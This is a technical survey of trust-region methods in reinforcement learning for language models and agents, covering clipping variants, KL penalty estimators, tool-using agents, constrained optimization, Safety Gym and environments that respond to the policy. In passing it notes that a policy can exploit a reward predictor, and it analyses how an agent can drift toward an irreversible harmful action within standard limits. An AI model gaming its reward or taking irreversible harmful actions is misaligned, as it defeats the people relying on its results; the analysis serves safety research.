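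### The case for looser limits

The simplest way to address the problem of rare tokens is to raise the upper clipping limit. DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, commonly uses ε = 0.28 above and 0.2 below. A token with positive advantage and a probability of 1% can then rise to 1.28% before its gradient disappears, instead of 1.2%. This is meant to keep the model sampling unusual continuations long enough to learn from them.

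Qi and colleagues tested a more extreme form of this idea on a 1.7-billion-parameter model by removing clipping for tokens with a probability below 10%, and the model learned much faster. Most of the tokens that standard clipping had blocked were rare. In a related run, the most frequently blocked tokens included digits and words such as "Wait" and "Thus", but also "the".

Removing only the upper limit for rare tokens kept the policy's entropy high but did little to speed up learning. Removing only the lower limit sped up learning at first, but then entropy and reward fell. Removing both limits worked best. So raising the upper limit alone may address the less important half of the problem, at least for this model.

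Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ETR*, adjust the limit to the answer and the question. Their elastic trust region starts from the objective r × A − (β/2)(r − 1)², which is highest at r = 1 + A/β. A larger advantage therefore justifies a larger change. The method sets

ε = 0.2 + 0.1 × tanh(A) + 0.1 × 4p(1 − p)

where p is the share of correct answers to the question. The middle term widens the interval for good answers and narrows it for bad ones. The last term is largest when half the answers are correct, because such questions give the most information.

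They compared this rule with fixed limits on three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. The scores are average percentages of correct answers over four sets of competition problems, with 32 attempts at each problem:

| Model | ε = 0.2 | Raised limit, ε = 0.28 | Elastic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 47.1 | 48.7 | 51.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 7.3 | 7.6 | 11.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Math | 33.8 | 41.2 | 42.4 |

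On Qwen3-8B-Base, entropy fell almost to zero with ε = 0.2, and the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts eventually declined. The raised limit prevented this, but entropy oscillated and then kept climbing. With the elastic rule, entropy dipped and then recovered.

It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from adapting the limit. With Zhang and colleagues' groups of eight answers, the formula gives correct answers an ε between about 0.28 and 0.38, depending on how many are correct. The elastic rule is therefore nearly always looser for tokens in correct answers than the raised limit it was compared with. A fixed upper limit of about 0.36 would have been a more informative comparison.

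CISPO (clipped importance sampling policy optimization) goes further by never dropping a token from an update. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), which introduced it, reports that clipping removed rare tokens from all updates after the first on each batch. CISPO multiplies each token's ordinary policy gradient by the probability ratio and caps that multiplier. The cap limits the weight on each token's gradient, but not how far the policy can move. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the cap as accepting some bias to reduce noise while keeping every token's gradient.

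The table applies the rules to the two tokens from the earlier example and shows whether each token's own gradient continues to push it in the same direction:

| Rule | Good token, 0.0001 to 0.01 | Bad token, 0.99 to 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping, ε = 0.2 | No | Yes |
| Clipping, upper ε = 0.28 | No | Yes |
| Elastic trust region, eight answers | No | Yes, unless six or more answers were correct |
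| CISPO, cap of 5 | Yes, with a weight of 5 instead of 100 | Yes |
| DPPO, total variation of 0.15 | Yes | No |
| DPPO, total variation of 0.2 | Yes | Yes |

Large-scale use supports CISPO. According to *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026), a 2025 study by Khatri and colleagues found that it had the best final performance of the language-model methods developed in the preceding year. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) reports using it to train agents, with an upper limit on the weight but no lower limit. These results count against the claim that training always needs a trust region, but developers may also be controlling the mismatch in other ways.

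### Larger runs

Qi and colleagues compared DPPO with CISPO and a version of GRPO with a raised upper limit in five larger settings. All three methods used the probabilities from the program that generated the text as the reference. They trained the models on about 13,000 maths problems and tested them on the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions, with 32 attempts per question.

Four settings used Qwen3 models with 30 billion parameters. These are mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, so the writing program and the training program may send the same token through different ones. *Router replay* addresses this by recording which sub-networks the writing program used and making the training program use them again.

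| Model and setting | GRPO, raised limit | CISPO | DPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30B base model | Slower, lower final scores | Sudden collapse | Stable |
| 30B base model, router replay | Lower final scores | Below DPPO | Stable, further gain from replay |
| 30B model already trained to reason | Collapse | Below DPPO | Stable |
| 8B base model | Lower final scores | Gradual decline, mainly on AIME 2025 | Stable |
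| 30B base model, small set of added weights trained | Lower final scores | Marked fluctuations | Stable |

DPPO without router replay also outperformed both baselines with router replay, which is good evidence that the form of the limit matters beyond its effect on the mismatch. The size of each lead is uncertain, because the shading around the published curves shows the unsmoothed scores rather than the spread between repeated runs. The consistent order across five settings is more convincing than the result in any one, although four of the five start from closely related models.

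DPPO also raised reward faster and further than GRPO when Qi and colleagues trained models with 9 and 4 billion parameters on general conversation, using rewards from a model that predicts human preferences. A higher predicted reward alone would be weak evidence of better responses, since a policy can learn to exploit the predictor. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the smaller model won 80.9% of comparisons after a correction for response length, and 79.9% without it.

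*Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* treats PPO and DPPO as cases of one scheme, in which each method combines a divergence with a way to estimate it. PPO and the total-variation version of DPPO use the same divergence and differ only in how they estimate it. On this view, DPPO's results are stronger evidence for the value of a better estimate than for the value of a tighter limit on the divergence.

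### Estimating the penalty towards the reference

The way a run estimates its reference-policy penalty can also decide whether training succeeds. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compared two common estimates of the KL divergence. For a recorded token, K1 is log(new/reference), where "new" and "reference" stand for the two policies' probabilities. K3 is

r − 1 − log r, with r = reference/new

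Suppose the new policy gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each, and the reference gives them 0.25 and 0.75. K1 is 0.69 for the first token and −0.41 for the second, while K3 is 0.19 and 0.09. Both average 0.144, the true KL divergence, but K3 varies less.

A KL estimate can be accurate on average and still give an inaccurate gradient. The gradient depends partly on whether the estimate is placed in the reward or, as in GRPO, directly in the objective. In the objective, K1's gradient is ∇ log π for the recorded token, which averages to zero under the current policy because the probabilities must add up to 1. The penalty then adds noise without moving the policy towards the reference on average.

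K3 in the objective pulls the policy back towards the reference. For a single token, however, its average gradient is that of KL(reference ‖ new), whereas GRPO's stated objective uses KL(new ‖ reference). K3 therefore penalises dropping the reference's tokens more heavily than adding new ones.

| Estimate | Where it enters | Gradient correct on average? | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | Reward | Yes | Stable |
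| K1 | Objective | No | Unstable |
| K3 | Reward | No | Collapsed |
| K3 | Objective, as in GRPO | No | Stable |

Shah and colleagues obtained these results by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on maths problems, with responses of up to 1,024 tokens and data from the current policy. With K1 in the objective, the Qwen model became unstable at β = 0.1 and β = 1, and the Llama model at every tested value except 0.1. Settings with a correct average gradient performed better on maths and on university-level science questions outside the training data. In a separate test with outdated data, a KL penalty helped stabilise training, even though none of the four estimates has an exact gradient on such data.

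A clipping limit without such a penalty does not protect earlier abilities. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, studied how GRPO changes its own training data even when the questions and the checking program stay the same. If all answers to a question are correct, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. A group of eight answers gives a training signal 99% of the time when the model solves the question half the time, but only 8% of the time when its success rate is 1%, so a lost ability can be slow to return.

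To isolate this effect, they collected successful answers from GRPO runs and trained new copies of the model to imitate them. One copy received the answers in their original order, the other in random order. The original order caused more forgetting in all six combinations of model and subject. On maths, the Qwen2.5-3B copy trained in the original order solved 52% of problems at least once in 64 attempts, compared with 59% for the copy trained in random order. Adding earlier successes to the current training data reduced forgetting in every combination. The environment in these experiments is fixed in the theorem's sense.

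### Agents that use tools

When a model can call tools, the next state also depends on what the tools return. The bound for text still holds if each tool responds to the same history in the same way under both policies, with T counting only the tokens the model writes. The tools' probabilities then cancel out of the ratios. If a tool edits a file or database, the state must also include the contents of that file or database. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* treats each state and action as a separate training sample, so the surrounding software can shorten or rewrite the record of earlier steps without the policy having to predict those changes.

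Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, compared training recipes on TravelPlanner, where a model searches for flights, hotels and other services and then writes an itinerary that meets the user's constraints. The successful demonstrations that they used to prepare the models had an average of 9.2 tool calls and 10,300 tokens. They tested GRPO, DAPO and ARPO, a method that starts extra attempts at points where the model is uncertain. The scores are the percentages of 1,000 test tasks in which the itinerary met every constraint:

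| Model size | GRPO | DAPO | ARPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 30.1 | 36.9 | 37.5 |
| 3 billion | 48.2 | 45.6 | 47.5 |
| 7 billion | 62.8 | 58.4 | 58.3 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that small models benefit from more elaborate exploration, while larger ones do as well or better with plain GRPO. GRPO also used less compute, taking 368 GPU hours for the 7-billion-parameter run, compared with 547 for ARPO. With 1,000 test tasks, sampling error alone gives the difference between two scores a standard error of about two percentage points. The result for the smallest model is therefore fairly clear, but the differences at 3 billion parameters may be due to chance.

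The comparison provides little evidence about trust regions, because all three methods used a raised upper clipping limit and no reference-policy penalty. DAPO differed from GRPO in this comparison only in discarding groups of attempts with equal rewards. In a small multi-turn experiment, Qi and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on easy Sudoku puzzles and changed only the trust-region rule that blocks updates. The model learned faster with DPPO than with ratio clipping.

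Wu and colleagues also made tools fail at random during training and then tested the 3-billion-parameter model with working tools. Failure rates of up to 5% made little difference, but at 10% training became slower and less stable, and the final success rate dropped noticeably. The failures did not depend on the policy, so the transition function stayed fixed, but they made it harder for the agent to complete tasks and earn informative rewards.

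Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization*, considered changes to the policy after training. Developers often remove parts of a network or round its weights to make it cheaper to run. Wang and colleagues extend TRPO's bound to an update whose old and new policies both undergo the same random disturbance. Let m be the average surrogate gain minus the average quadratic penalty, and v an upper limit on how much the true improvement varies between disturbances, measured as a variance. With probability at least 1 − β, the improvement is at least

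m − √(v(1 − β)/β)

A 90% chance of improvement means β is 0.1, so m must be at least three times √v. An update that satisfies the original bound on average can still fail this test if its effect varies too much. The result covers a damaged policy but not a changed environment, because the transition function is the same for every disturbance.

The method adds noise during training, with less noise in the most sensitive parts of the network. The experiments used a 1.5-billion-parameter model on WebShop, a simulated online shop with up to 15 steps per task. Removing 20% of the channels in the model's feed-forward layers cut the agent's success rate from 57% to 2% with ordinary training, and from 60% to 12% with the method. Rounding the weights to six bits cut it from 57% to 45% with ordinary training, and from 60% to 56% with the method. These results, averaged over three seeds, support the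 training method more than the theorem, because the algorithm uses PPO clipping and rough substitutes for the quantities in the bound.

An agent's changes do not persist from one episode to the next in any of these studies. TravelPlanner's tools only look up information in a local database. An agent can buy a product in WebShop or move objects in ALFWorld, the simulated household that Wang and colleagues also used. However, their bound and tests treat each task as a new episode, with a starting state that earlier actions cannot affect.

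## Lasting and irreversible actions under fixed rules

Suppose an agent can press a switch whose effect nothing can undo. At each step it presses with probability 0.001, and an update raises this to 0.011. The switch works the same way under both policies, so every bound for a fixed environment applies. Before the press, the KL divergence from the old policy to the new one is

0.001 × log(0.001/0.011) + 0.999 × log(0.999/0.989) ≈ 0.0077

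Raising the probability that an agent presses a switch from 0.001 to 0.011 per step stays within TRPO's usual KL limit of 0.01. Yet over 200 steps, the probability that the agent presses the switch at least once rises from 1 − 0.999^200 = 18% to 1 − 0.989^200 = 89%. With γ = 0.99, the share of discounted time after the first press rises from 9% to 52%.

The divergence is small because both policies leave the switch alone at nearly every step. But the agent faces the same choice repeatedly, and a single press determines the outcome. A trust region also limits only the change in the press probability, not its level. Over 5,000 steps, even the old policy would have a 99% chance of pressing the switch at least once.

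### What the theorem and clipping allow

Suppose the agent earns 1 at every step after the press and nothing before it. The update raises the return from 9 to 52, while the surrogate predicts 91. Pressing has an advantage of 90 and the total variation is 0.01, so the penalty in Theorem 1 is 39,600 × 90 × 0.01², or about 356. Subtracting this from 91 gives a lower bound of about −265 on the new return, which is uninformative because no return here can be negative.

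At this discount factor, Theorem 1 cannot guarantee an improvement when the total variation exceeds about 0.005, and the total variation of this update is twice that. In this example the limit is lower, about 0.0023, which would let the press probability rise to 0.0033. Even that step would raise the chance of a press within 200 steps from 18% to 48%. The guarantee allows this increase because it covers only the return, which pressing increases.

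If the agent instead earned 1 before the press and nothing after it, the surrogate would fall and TRPO would reject the update, provided its advantage estimates were accurate. But those estimates would rest on very few examples, because a batch of 2,048 steps taken before the press contains about two presses on average, and 13% of such batches contain none.

The reward may also not depend on the press, for example if the switch erases a record that the reward leaves out. If the agent's only decision is whether to press, every advantage is zero and so is the theorem's penalty. The return cannot fall at any press probability, so the guarantee holds but does not protect the record.

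PPO's clipping affects the probability of pressing the switch very differently depending on whether the recorded action is a press. With ε = 0.2, a recorded press stops pushing the probability of pressing up once it reaches 0.0012. The example update, with a ratio of 11, goes far past this point. For a recorded step without a press, the ratio is calculated from the probability of not pressing. If that step's estimated advantage is negative, the objective rewards cutting this probability by a fifth, from 0.999 to 0.799. The agent then has about a 0.2 probability of pressing at each step and an 89% chance of pressing within ten steps.

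When the advantages are exact, this second push is weak. After clipping removes the gradient from the recorded presses, the other steps push the press probability up only about a thousandth as hard. Errors in the estimated advantages can make the push much stronger.

| Policy | Probability of pressing at each step | Probability of a press within 200 steps | Discounted share after the press |
|---|---|---|---|
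| Old policy | 0.1% | 18% | 9% |
| Clipping, pressing 20% more likely | 0.12% | 21% | 11% |
| Largest step that Theorem 1 certifies when pressing earns reward | 0.33% | 48% | 25% |
| Example update, KL of 0.0077 | 1.1% | 89% | 52% |
| Clipping, not pressing 20% less likely | 20% | Almost 100% | 95% |

### How far the visited states can shift

The average-divergence bounds rest on a limit for the change in the state-visitation distribution, which Achiam and colleagues proved for a fixed transition function:

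TV(new visitation, old visitation) ≤ γ/(1 − γ) × E_old[ TV(s) ]

At each step, differences between the policies' choices shift some probability to different next states, by at most the average total variation between the policies. This shift may last for the rest of the run, and the later steps have a total discounted weight of γ + γ² + … = γ/(1 − γ), which is 99 at γ = 0.99.

For the switch, the average total variation is 0.0091, so the visitation can shift by at most 0.90. The actual shift is 0.43. It is smaller than the bound because the new policy would soon press the switch in most of the other runs too, so an early press displaces a run for less time than the bound allows for.

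If the switch reset itself after one step, state visitation under the same two policies would differ by only 0.01. The action probabilities before the press are the same whether or not the switch resets, but the actions lead to different states. Neither a KL limit on actions nor clipping measures that difference.

*Optimistic Planning by Regularized Dynamic Programming* (2023) proves a similar bound for the KL divergence between two policies' visitation distributions, which describe how often each policy visits each combination of state and action. This divergence is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the average KL divergence between the policies. The proof uses the fact that passing two distributions through the same transition function cannot increase the KL divergence between them. At γ = 0.99, TRPO's limit of 0.01 therefore allows a visitation divergence of up to 1. The switch update produces a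 visitation divergence of 0.43, about 62 times its average policy divergence.

### States missing from the average

*Configurable Markov Decision Processes* (Metelli, Mutti and Restelli, 2018) points out that averaging the policy change over the states the old policy visits gives a tighter bound than using the largest change. But when a practical constraint uses this average, rarely visited states get little weight, so the average can stay small even if the policy changes drastically in them.

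Suppose the old policy presses the switch once in a million steps, and an update raises the probability to 0.009 per step. This change uses about 0.009 of TRPO's KL limit of 0.01. The states after the press make up only 0.01% of the old policy's discounted time, so the remaining 0.001 allows a KL divergence of nearly 10 there. That is enough to turn an even choice between two actions into a near certainty. The new policy has an 84% chance of pressing the switch within 200 steps, and the constraint barely limited how it behaves afterwards.

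A real batch would probably contain no states from after the press, so the measured average would not limit behaviour there. Changing the policy only in those states would do little harm, because the agent would still almost never reach them. The danger is a small change at the switch combined with a large one after it. Theorem 1 covers this case because it uses the largest change in any state, but the agent cannot measure that maximum from its data.

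### A separate limit on cost

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), the method that Achiam and colleagues built on their bound, lets a designer state what the agent should avoid separately from the reward. Each unsafe event has a cost, and the expected discounted total must stay below a limit d. At every update, CPO maximises the surrogate for the reward subject to two constraints:

old expected cost + 1/(1 − γ) × E_old[ A_C(s, a) ] ≤ d

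average KL(new ‖ old) ≤ δ

Here A_C is the cost advantage, or how much more cost an action leads to than the old policy's average behaviour. The actions come from the new policy, so the first constraint is a surrogate for the new policy's cost. Like TRPO, CPO solves an approximate version of this problem and checks the result with a line search. If no policy within the trust region seems to meet the cost limit, CPO takes a step chosen only to reduce the cost.

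Suppose every step after the press costs 1 and the limit is 10. The old policy's expected cost is 9. CPO's surrogate predicts a cost of 91 for the example update, well above the true 52, so CPO rejects it. With exact estimates, CPO would let the press probability rise only to about 0.0011. This restriction comes almost entirely from the cost constraint. The KL constraint would also reject the example update, whose divergence is 0.016 with the policies in the order CPO uses. But it would accept a press probability of 0.008, which means an 80% chance of a press within 200 steps.

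This protection works only if someone has listed the switch as a cost, and it applies only to the average over runs. At a press probability of 0.0011, the agent still presses the switch within 200 steps in one run in five. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against confusing a related group of methods for expected costs with a hard safety filter, which blocks unsafe actions as they arise. A limit of zero would rule out every costly run, because a cost that is never negative can average zero only if it is always zero. *SB-TRPO* (2025) tests CPO and other methods with this limit. A softmax policy cannot meet the limit exactly in the switch example, because it always gives pressing a probability above zero.

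CPO's surrogate can also underestimate the cost. If the update satisfies both constraints, the new policy's expected cost is at most

d + √(2δ) × γε_C/(1 − γ)²

where ε_C is the largest absolute expected cost advantage of the new policy in any state. The excess has the same form as the earlier limit on how much return one update can lose, so with δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99 it can again reach 1,400 × ε_C. Achiam and colleagues used γ = 0.995 in their experiments, which makes it about 5,600 × ε_C. If each unsafe step costs 1, no policy can have a discounted cost above 200, so the formula excludes nothing once ε_C exceeds about 0.035. It also assumes exact cost advantages.

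### From the first experiments to Safety Gym

CPO did much better in its first experiments than this formula guarantees. In one task, simulated robots earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay in a narrower safe zone. In the other, they collected apples and had to avoid bombs. The robots were a point mass, a four-legged "ant" and a simple humanoid. The experiments covered five combinations of robot and task, each with five or ten random seeds. In all five combinations, CPO quickly brought the cost close to its limit and kept it there.

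The main comparison was with a *Lagrangian* method, which subtracts the cost from the reward with a penalty coefficient and adjusts that coefficient after each update. It usually met the limit by the end of training but often exceeded it along the way. In the ant's circle task, the cost jumped when the ant learned to run, because the coefficient rose too slowly. CPO instead calculates its coefficient from scratch at every update. Results with a fixed penalty depended heavily on the chosen coefficient. In the same task, a coefficient of 1 led to huge costs, while with 5 the ant never learned to earn any reward.

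In four of the five combinations, CPO used a network that predicted whether the robot would soon enter an unsafe state. Adding this prediction to the cost created a safety margin. Without the prediction, CPO still nearly met the true limit.

Ray, Achiam and Amodei then built a harder set of tests, Safety Gym, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. A robot has to reach goals, press buttons or push a box while avoiding hazards, fragile vases and moving objects, and the layout changes with every episode. The researchers set the limit at an average cost of 25 per 1,000-step episode and trained three seeds in each of the 18 environments with safety constraints. The table gives averages relative to ordinary PPO, which ignores cost. "Excess cost" is the amount above the limit at the end of training.

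| Method | Reward | Excess cost | Cost over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| PPO with a Lagrangian penalty | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO with a Lagrangian penalty | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |

CPO removed only about 40% of the excess cost, while the Lagrangian methods removed nearly all of it but lost most of the reward. On the four-legged robot, CPO's excess cost was slightly higher than PPO's. Ray and colleagues attribute CPO's failures to approximation errors and note that the results contradict the earlier comparison. They left out the predictor of unsafe states and tuned every method by hand, so CPO might have done better with more work. Still, a bias against CPO is unlikely, because Achiam helped design both CPO and the benchmark. Achiam's later thesis, *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement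 Learning* (2021), describes how these results led to Lagrangian methods that adjust the penalty with a feedback controller.

*SafeOR-Gym* (2025) tested algorithms on operations-research problems and found CPO among the most stable at balancing reward and cost. *CSPO* (2026), however, notes that methods like CPO have guarantees only under idealised assumptions and are sensitive to approximation errors in practice. It also describes C-TRPO, a variant that changes the measure of distance so that the trust region contains only safe policies. A newer method, from *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026), violated the limit in fewer than 0.5% of episodes on two tasks from Safety Gym's successor, with returns close to the best of the older methods. On a third task, it gave up some return to reduce violations.

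These benchmarks provide little information about irreversible harm. A robot that enters a hazard in Safety Gym can drive out again, and the environment resets for the next episode. Ray and colleagues observe that standard methods without stored experience or a model of the environment must keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them. That is acceptable in a simulator, but in a world with one irreversible switch, the first unsafe event would already cause permanent harm. Ray and colleagues also reject reversibility as a general test of safety, because it would forbid good irreversible actions as well as bad ones. For example, it would keep the cleaning robot out of the workshop that doubles its reward.

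### Limiting the visited states directly

Another approach is to limit the change in the visitation distribution. Relative entropy policy search (REPS), which Peters and co-authors introduced in 2010, limits the KL divergence between the new and old joint distributions over states and actions. With a limit of 0.01, the agent could raise its press probability from 0.001 to only about 0.0015, and the chance of a press within 200 steps would rise from 18% to 27% instead of 89%. Not all versions of REPS limit this divergence; the one in *Learning walk and trot from the same objective* (2019) limits the change in a distribution over policy parameters, so the visited states can still change greatly.

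Touati, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Stable Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Divergence Regularization*, apply the idea to neural networks. They argue that limiting action probabilities is a poor substitute for limiting visitation, because the bound that connects the two contains the factor 1/(1 − γ). Their method, PPO-DICE, keeps PPO's clipped objective and subtracts a penalty on the KL divergence between the new and old visitation distributions.

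The difficulty is to estimate this divergence without running the new policy. It equals the highest value that any test function f of states and actions can give to

E_new[ f ] − log E_old[ e^f ]

Touati and colleagues rewrite the first average so that it needs no data from the new policy. They treat f as a reward and define g as the new policy's expected discounted total of f. The first average is then 1 − γ times the average of g at the start of a run. At any recorded step, f equals g minus γ times the expected g at the next step, with the next action drawn from the new policy. A second neural network learns g from the recorded transitions, which remain valid for the new policy because the transition function is fixed.

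PPO-DICE had a higher average score than PPO in 13 of 19 Atari games, with ten seeds per game. The difference exceeded two standard errors in only six of the 19 games, four in favour of PPO-DICE and two in favour of PPO. PPO-DICE also did better in most of the simulated-robot tasks. Two settings of its second network received extra tuning, while the settings that both methods shared stayed at their recommended values. Without clipping, PPO-DICE learned faster at first and then collapsed, so in practice the visitation penalty supplements a limit on action probabilities rather than replacing it.

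*Divergence-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2019) also accounts for future states by adding the policies' later differences to the advantage. Touati and colleagues point out that it still compares action probabilities, weighted by how often the agent visits each state. For the switch update, this weighted difference is below 0.01 whichever policy's visit frequencies are used, so a limit of 0.01 would not stop the update.

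Even a penalty on the true visitation divergence needs data about where actions lead. If the batch contains no switch press, PPO-DICE's second network has to estimate what follows one without data, and a wrong estimate can make the update look harmless. Small changes can also add up over repeated updates, as they do under TRPO. With a visitation limit of 0.01 per update, seven or eight updates in the same direction would raise the share of discounted visitation that falls after the press from 9% to 52%. The agent would collect new data between updates, but it could discover that pressing the switch is harmful only by pressing it.

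## Proofs for environments that respond to the policy

The improvement theorem applies to an environment with a switch, even a harmful one, as long as the switch works the same way under every policy. It doesn't apply if changing the policy changes how the switch works. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) expect this kind of change to be common after deployment, because the more a policy exploits a pattern in people's behaviour, the more reason people have to change it.

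### Stability and optimality

Mandal and colleagues give every policy π its own transition function and rewards, while the states, actions and discount factor stay the same. A return then depends on two policies, the one that acts and the one that shaped the environment. J(π; σ) denotes the return of policy π in the environment that policy σ brings about. An agent that deploys π receives J(π; π) once the environment has responded.

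A policy π is *performatively stable* if, for every alternative π′,

J(π; π) ≥ J(π′; π)

and *performatively optimal* if, for every alternative π′,

J(π; π) ≥ J(π′; π′)

The first condition evaluates each alternative policy in the environment that π has produced. If π satisfies this condition, retraining on current data gives no reason to change it. The second condition evaluates each alternative in the environment that the alternative would produce if the agent deployed it.

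Stable and optimal policies can differ even with a single state. In an example from Mandal and colleagues, a policy takes the first of two actions with probability θ, and the strength of the environment's response is set to 0.2. The first action gives a reward of 0.5 − 0.2θ and the second gives 0.5 + 0.2θ. The second action gives more whenever θ is above zero, so the only stable policy never takes the first action, and its average reward is 0.5 per step. The optimal policy takes the first action a quarter of the time. The rewards are then 0.45 and 0.55, for an average of 0.525. This policy isn't stable, because the second action gives more reward in the environment it produces, so retraining would shift the policy toward that action.

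### Two extra terms in the lemma

Basu and colleagues extend the performance difference lemma to this setting. For an old and a new policy,

J(new; new) − J(old; old) = 1/(1 − γ) × E[ A(s, a) + Δr(s, a) + γ Σ ΔP(s′ | s, a) V_new(s′) ]

E averages over the states and actions that the new policy would produce in the old environment, and A is the old policy's advantage in that environment. Δr and ΔP are the changes in rewards and transition probabilities. The sum runs over possible next states s′, and V_new is the new policy's value in the new environment.

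The proof uses an intermediate case, the new policy in the old environment. Moving from the old policy to this case changes only the policy, so the original lemma applies and gives the advantage term. Switching to the new environment while keeping the new policy then gives the other two terms. The reward term measures the change in each action's reward, and the transition term measures the change in its next-state probabilities, weighted by the values of those states.

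Suppose the cleaning robot raises its probability of entering the workshop from 0.5 to 0.6, and the building's staff respond by keeping the door shut one time in five. If the door is shut, the robot earns nothing at that step and stays in the hall. The advantage term is +0.147, the same gain as before. The transition term is −0.387, because a fifth of the attempts now end in the hall, worth 7.26, instead of the workshop, worth 10. Together, the two terms lower the return from 7.5 to 7.26.

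### Shrinking the step

In a fixed environment, a step one tenth as long has about a hundredth of the error, so a short enough step is safe. This argument fails when the environment shifts in proportion to the policy change, because the advantage term and the two response terms then all shrink at the same rate.

Suppose each episode consists of one choice. The agent takes action A with probability p, and otherwise does nothing and earns nothing. A earns 1 if it succeeds, but the more the policy uses it, the less often it works: its success probability is 1 − 2p, or zero once p exceeds 0.5. The return is

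p(1 − 2p)

At p = 0.3, A succeeds 40% of the time. The surrogate objective treats that rate as fixed, so its slope is +0.4 and maximizing it would raise p. The true slope is 1 − 4p, which is −0.2 here.

| Change in p | Surrogate's gain | Effect of the response | True change in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.4 | +0.04 | −0.08 | −0.04 |
| 0.3 to 0.31 | +0.004 | −0.0062 | −0.0022 |
| 0.3 to 0.301 | +0.0004 | −0.000602 | −0.000202 |

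Any increase in p from 0.3, however small, lowers the return, so a trust region affects only how quickly the return falls. With a KL limit of 0.01, exact advantages and fresh data after each update, the policy moves from p = 0.3 to 0.5 in about three updates. With a limit of 0.0001, it takes about thirty. In both cases the return falls at every update and ends at zero, although p = 0.25 would earn 0.125. The policy is performatively stable at p = 0.5 and stops changing, because A never succeeds there and no alternative looks better.

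An agent that started at p = 0.1 would first improve from 0.08 to 0.125 and then follow the same surrogate past the optimum, so early progress is not evidence that later updates are safe.

More data of the same kind would not help either. A success rate of 40% at p = 0.3 fits both this environment and a fixed one where A succeeds 40% of the time whatever p is, which has a true slope of +0.4. We cannot tell the two apart using records from a single deployed policy, because those records contain no information about what happens when the policy changes.

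The environment's response can also make the surrogate too pessimistic. Suppose practice helps, so that A succeeds with probability p, and the alternative now always earns 0.4. At p = 0.3 the surrogate's slope is −0.1, but the true slope is +0.2. Following the surrogate from there leads to p = 0 and a return of 0.4, while always taking A would earn 1. Both p = 0 and p = 1 are stable, and p = 1 is optimal.

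Even a weak response from the environment can be enough to cancel the guarantee. Suppose that moving a fraction α of the action probabilities can move up to Lα of the transition probabilities, and that rewards stay between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, values lie between 0 and 100, so the transition term can be as large as 9,900 × Lα. The surrogate's gain is at most 200α if the largest advantage is 1. A proof that allows for the worst response can therefore guarantee an improvement only if L is below about 0.02, which means that moving 10% of the action probability shifts at most 0.2% of the transition probability. Actual responses may be much less harmful than this worst case. If the response grows with the square of the step, the small-step argument still holds, but a sudden response, such as a rule that takes effect when p passes a threshold, can cause a large loss after an arbitrarily small step.

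### When the new transition function is known

Metelli and colleagues derived an improvement bound that allows the policy and the transition function to change together. They had a different problem in mind, in which someone deliberately configures the environment, for example by adjusting a racing car's stability while a driver learns. But the bound holds for any two pairs of policy and transition function with the same rewards, including a pair in which the second is a response to the first. In terms of total variation it reads

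change in return ≥ (A_policy + A_env)/(1 − γ) − 2γΔQ/(1 − γ)² × [ p̄(p_max + e_max) + ē(p_max + γe_max) ]

Here p̄ and p_max are the average and largest total variation distance between the two policies, and ē and e_max are the same quantities for the two transition functions. Both averages use the old policy's visits in the old environment. ΔQ is the difference between the highest and lowest expected returns under the old policy, across all states and actions. A_policy is the usual average advantage of the new policy. A_env is the average gain from the new transitions, with next states valued by their expected return under the old policy.

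Each product in the brackets multiplies two changes, so the penalty is quadratic in the step even though the environment changes. The part of the environment's response that is linear in the step appears in A_env, which the bound includes exactly instead of replacing it with a worst-case estimate. For the robot and the door, the policy part is +0.167 and the environment part is −0.333. Their sum has the right sign and can be calculated without data from the new policy.

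It does require the new transition function, so the robot would have to know before the update that the staff will shut the door one time in five. Metelli and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable when someone is configuring the environment, and leave removing it to later work. Their algorithm also sets the size of the policy change and the size of the environment change separately, but when the environment responds to the policy, the policy change determines the environment change.

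The small-step guarantee still holds in an environment that responds to the policy if the agent can predict the response. If it cannot, it lacks the information needed to calculate the gain, and no choice of step length can make up for that.

Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Relative Policy-Transition Optimization for Fast Policy Transfer*, derive the same split between a policy gap and a transition gap in a different way. They want to move a policy from a simulator to a target environment, and they estimate the transition gap by combining values learned in the simulator with a few runs in the target. They can do this because the target already exists, whereas the environment that a new policy will create does not exist until someone deploys that policy.

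Total variation can also exaggerate a change in the environment. If a car's next position shifts by a centimetre and nothing is random, the total variation between the old and new positions is 1, the largest possible value. *Performance Improvement Bounds for Lipschitz Configurable Markov Decision Processes* (Metelli, 2024) instead uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move and would be one centimetre here. Its bound on the shift in visited states requires γL_p(1 + L_π) < 1, where L_p limits how much the next state can change as the current state and action change, and L_π limits how strongly the policy reacts to the state. If γ is 0.99 and L_p is 1, L_π has to be below about 0.01, so the policy can barely react to the state. The tighter of the paper's two improvement bounds also contains quantities that are usually unknown in practice.

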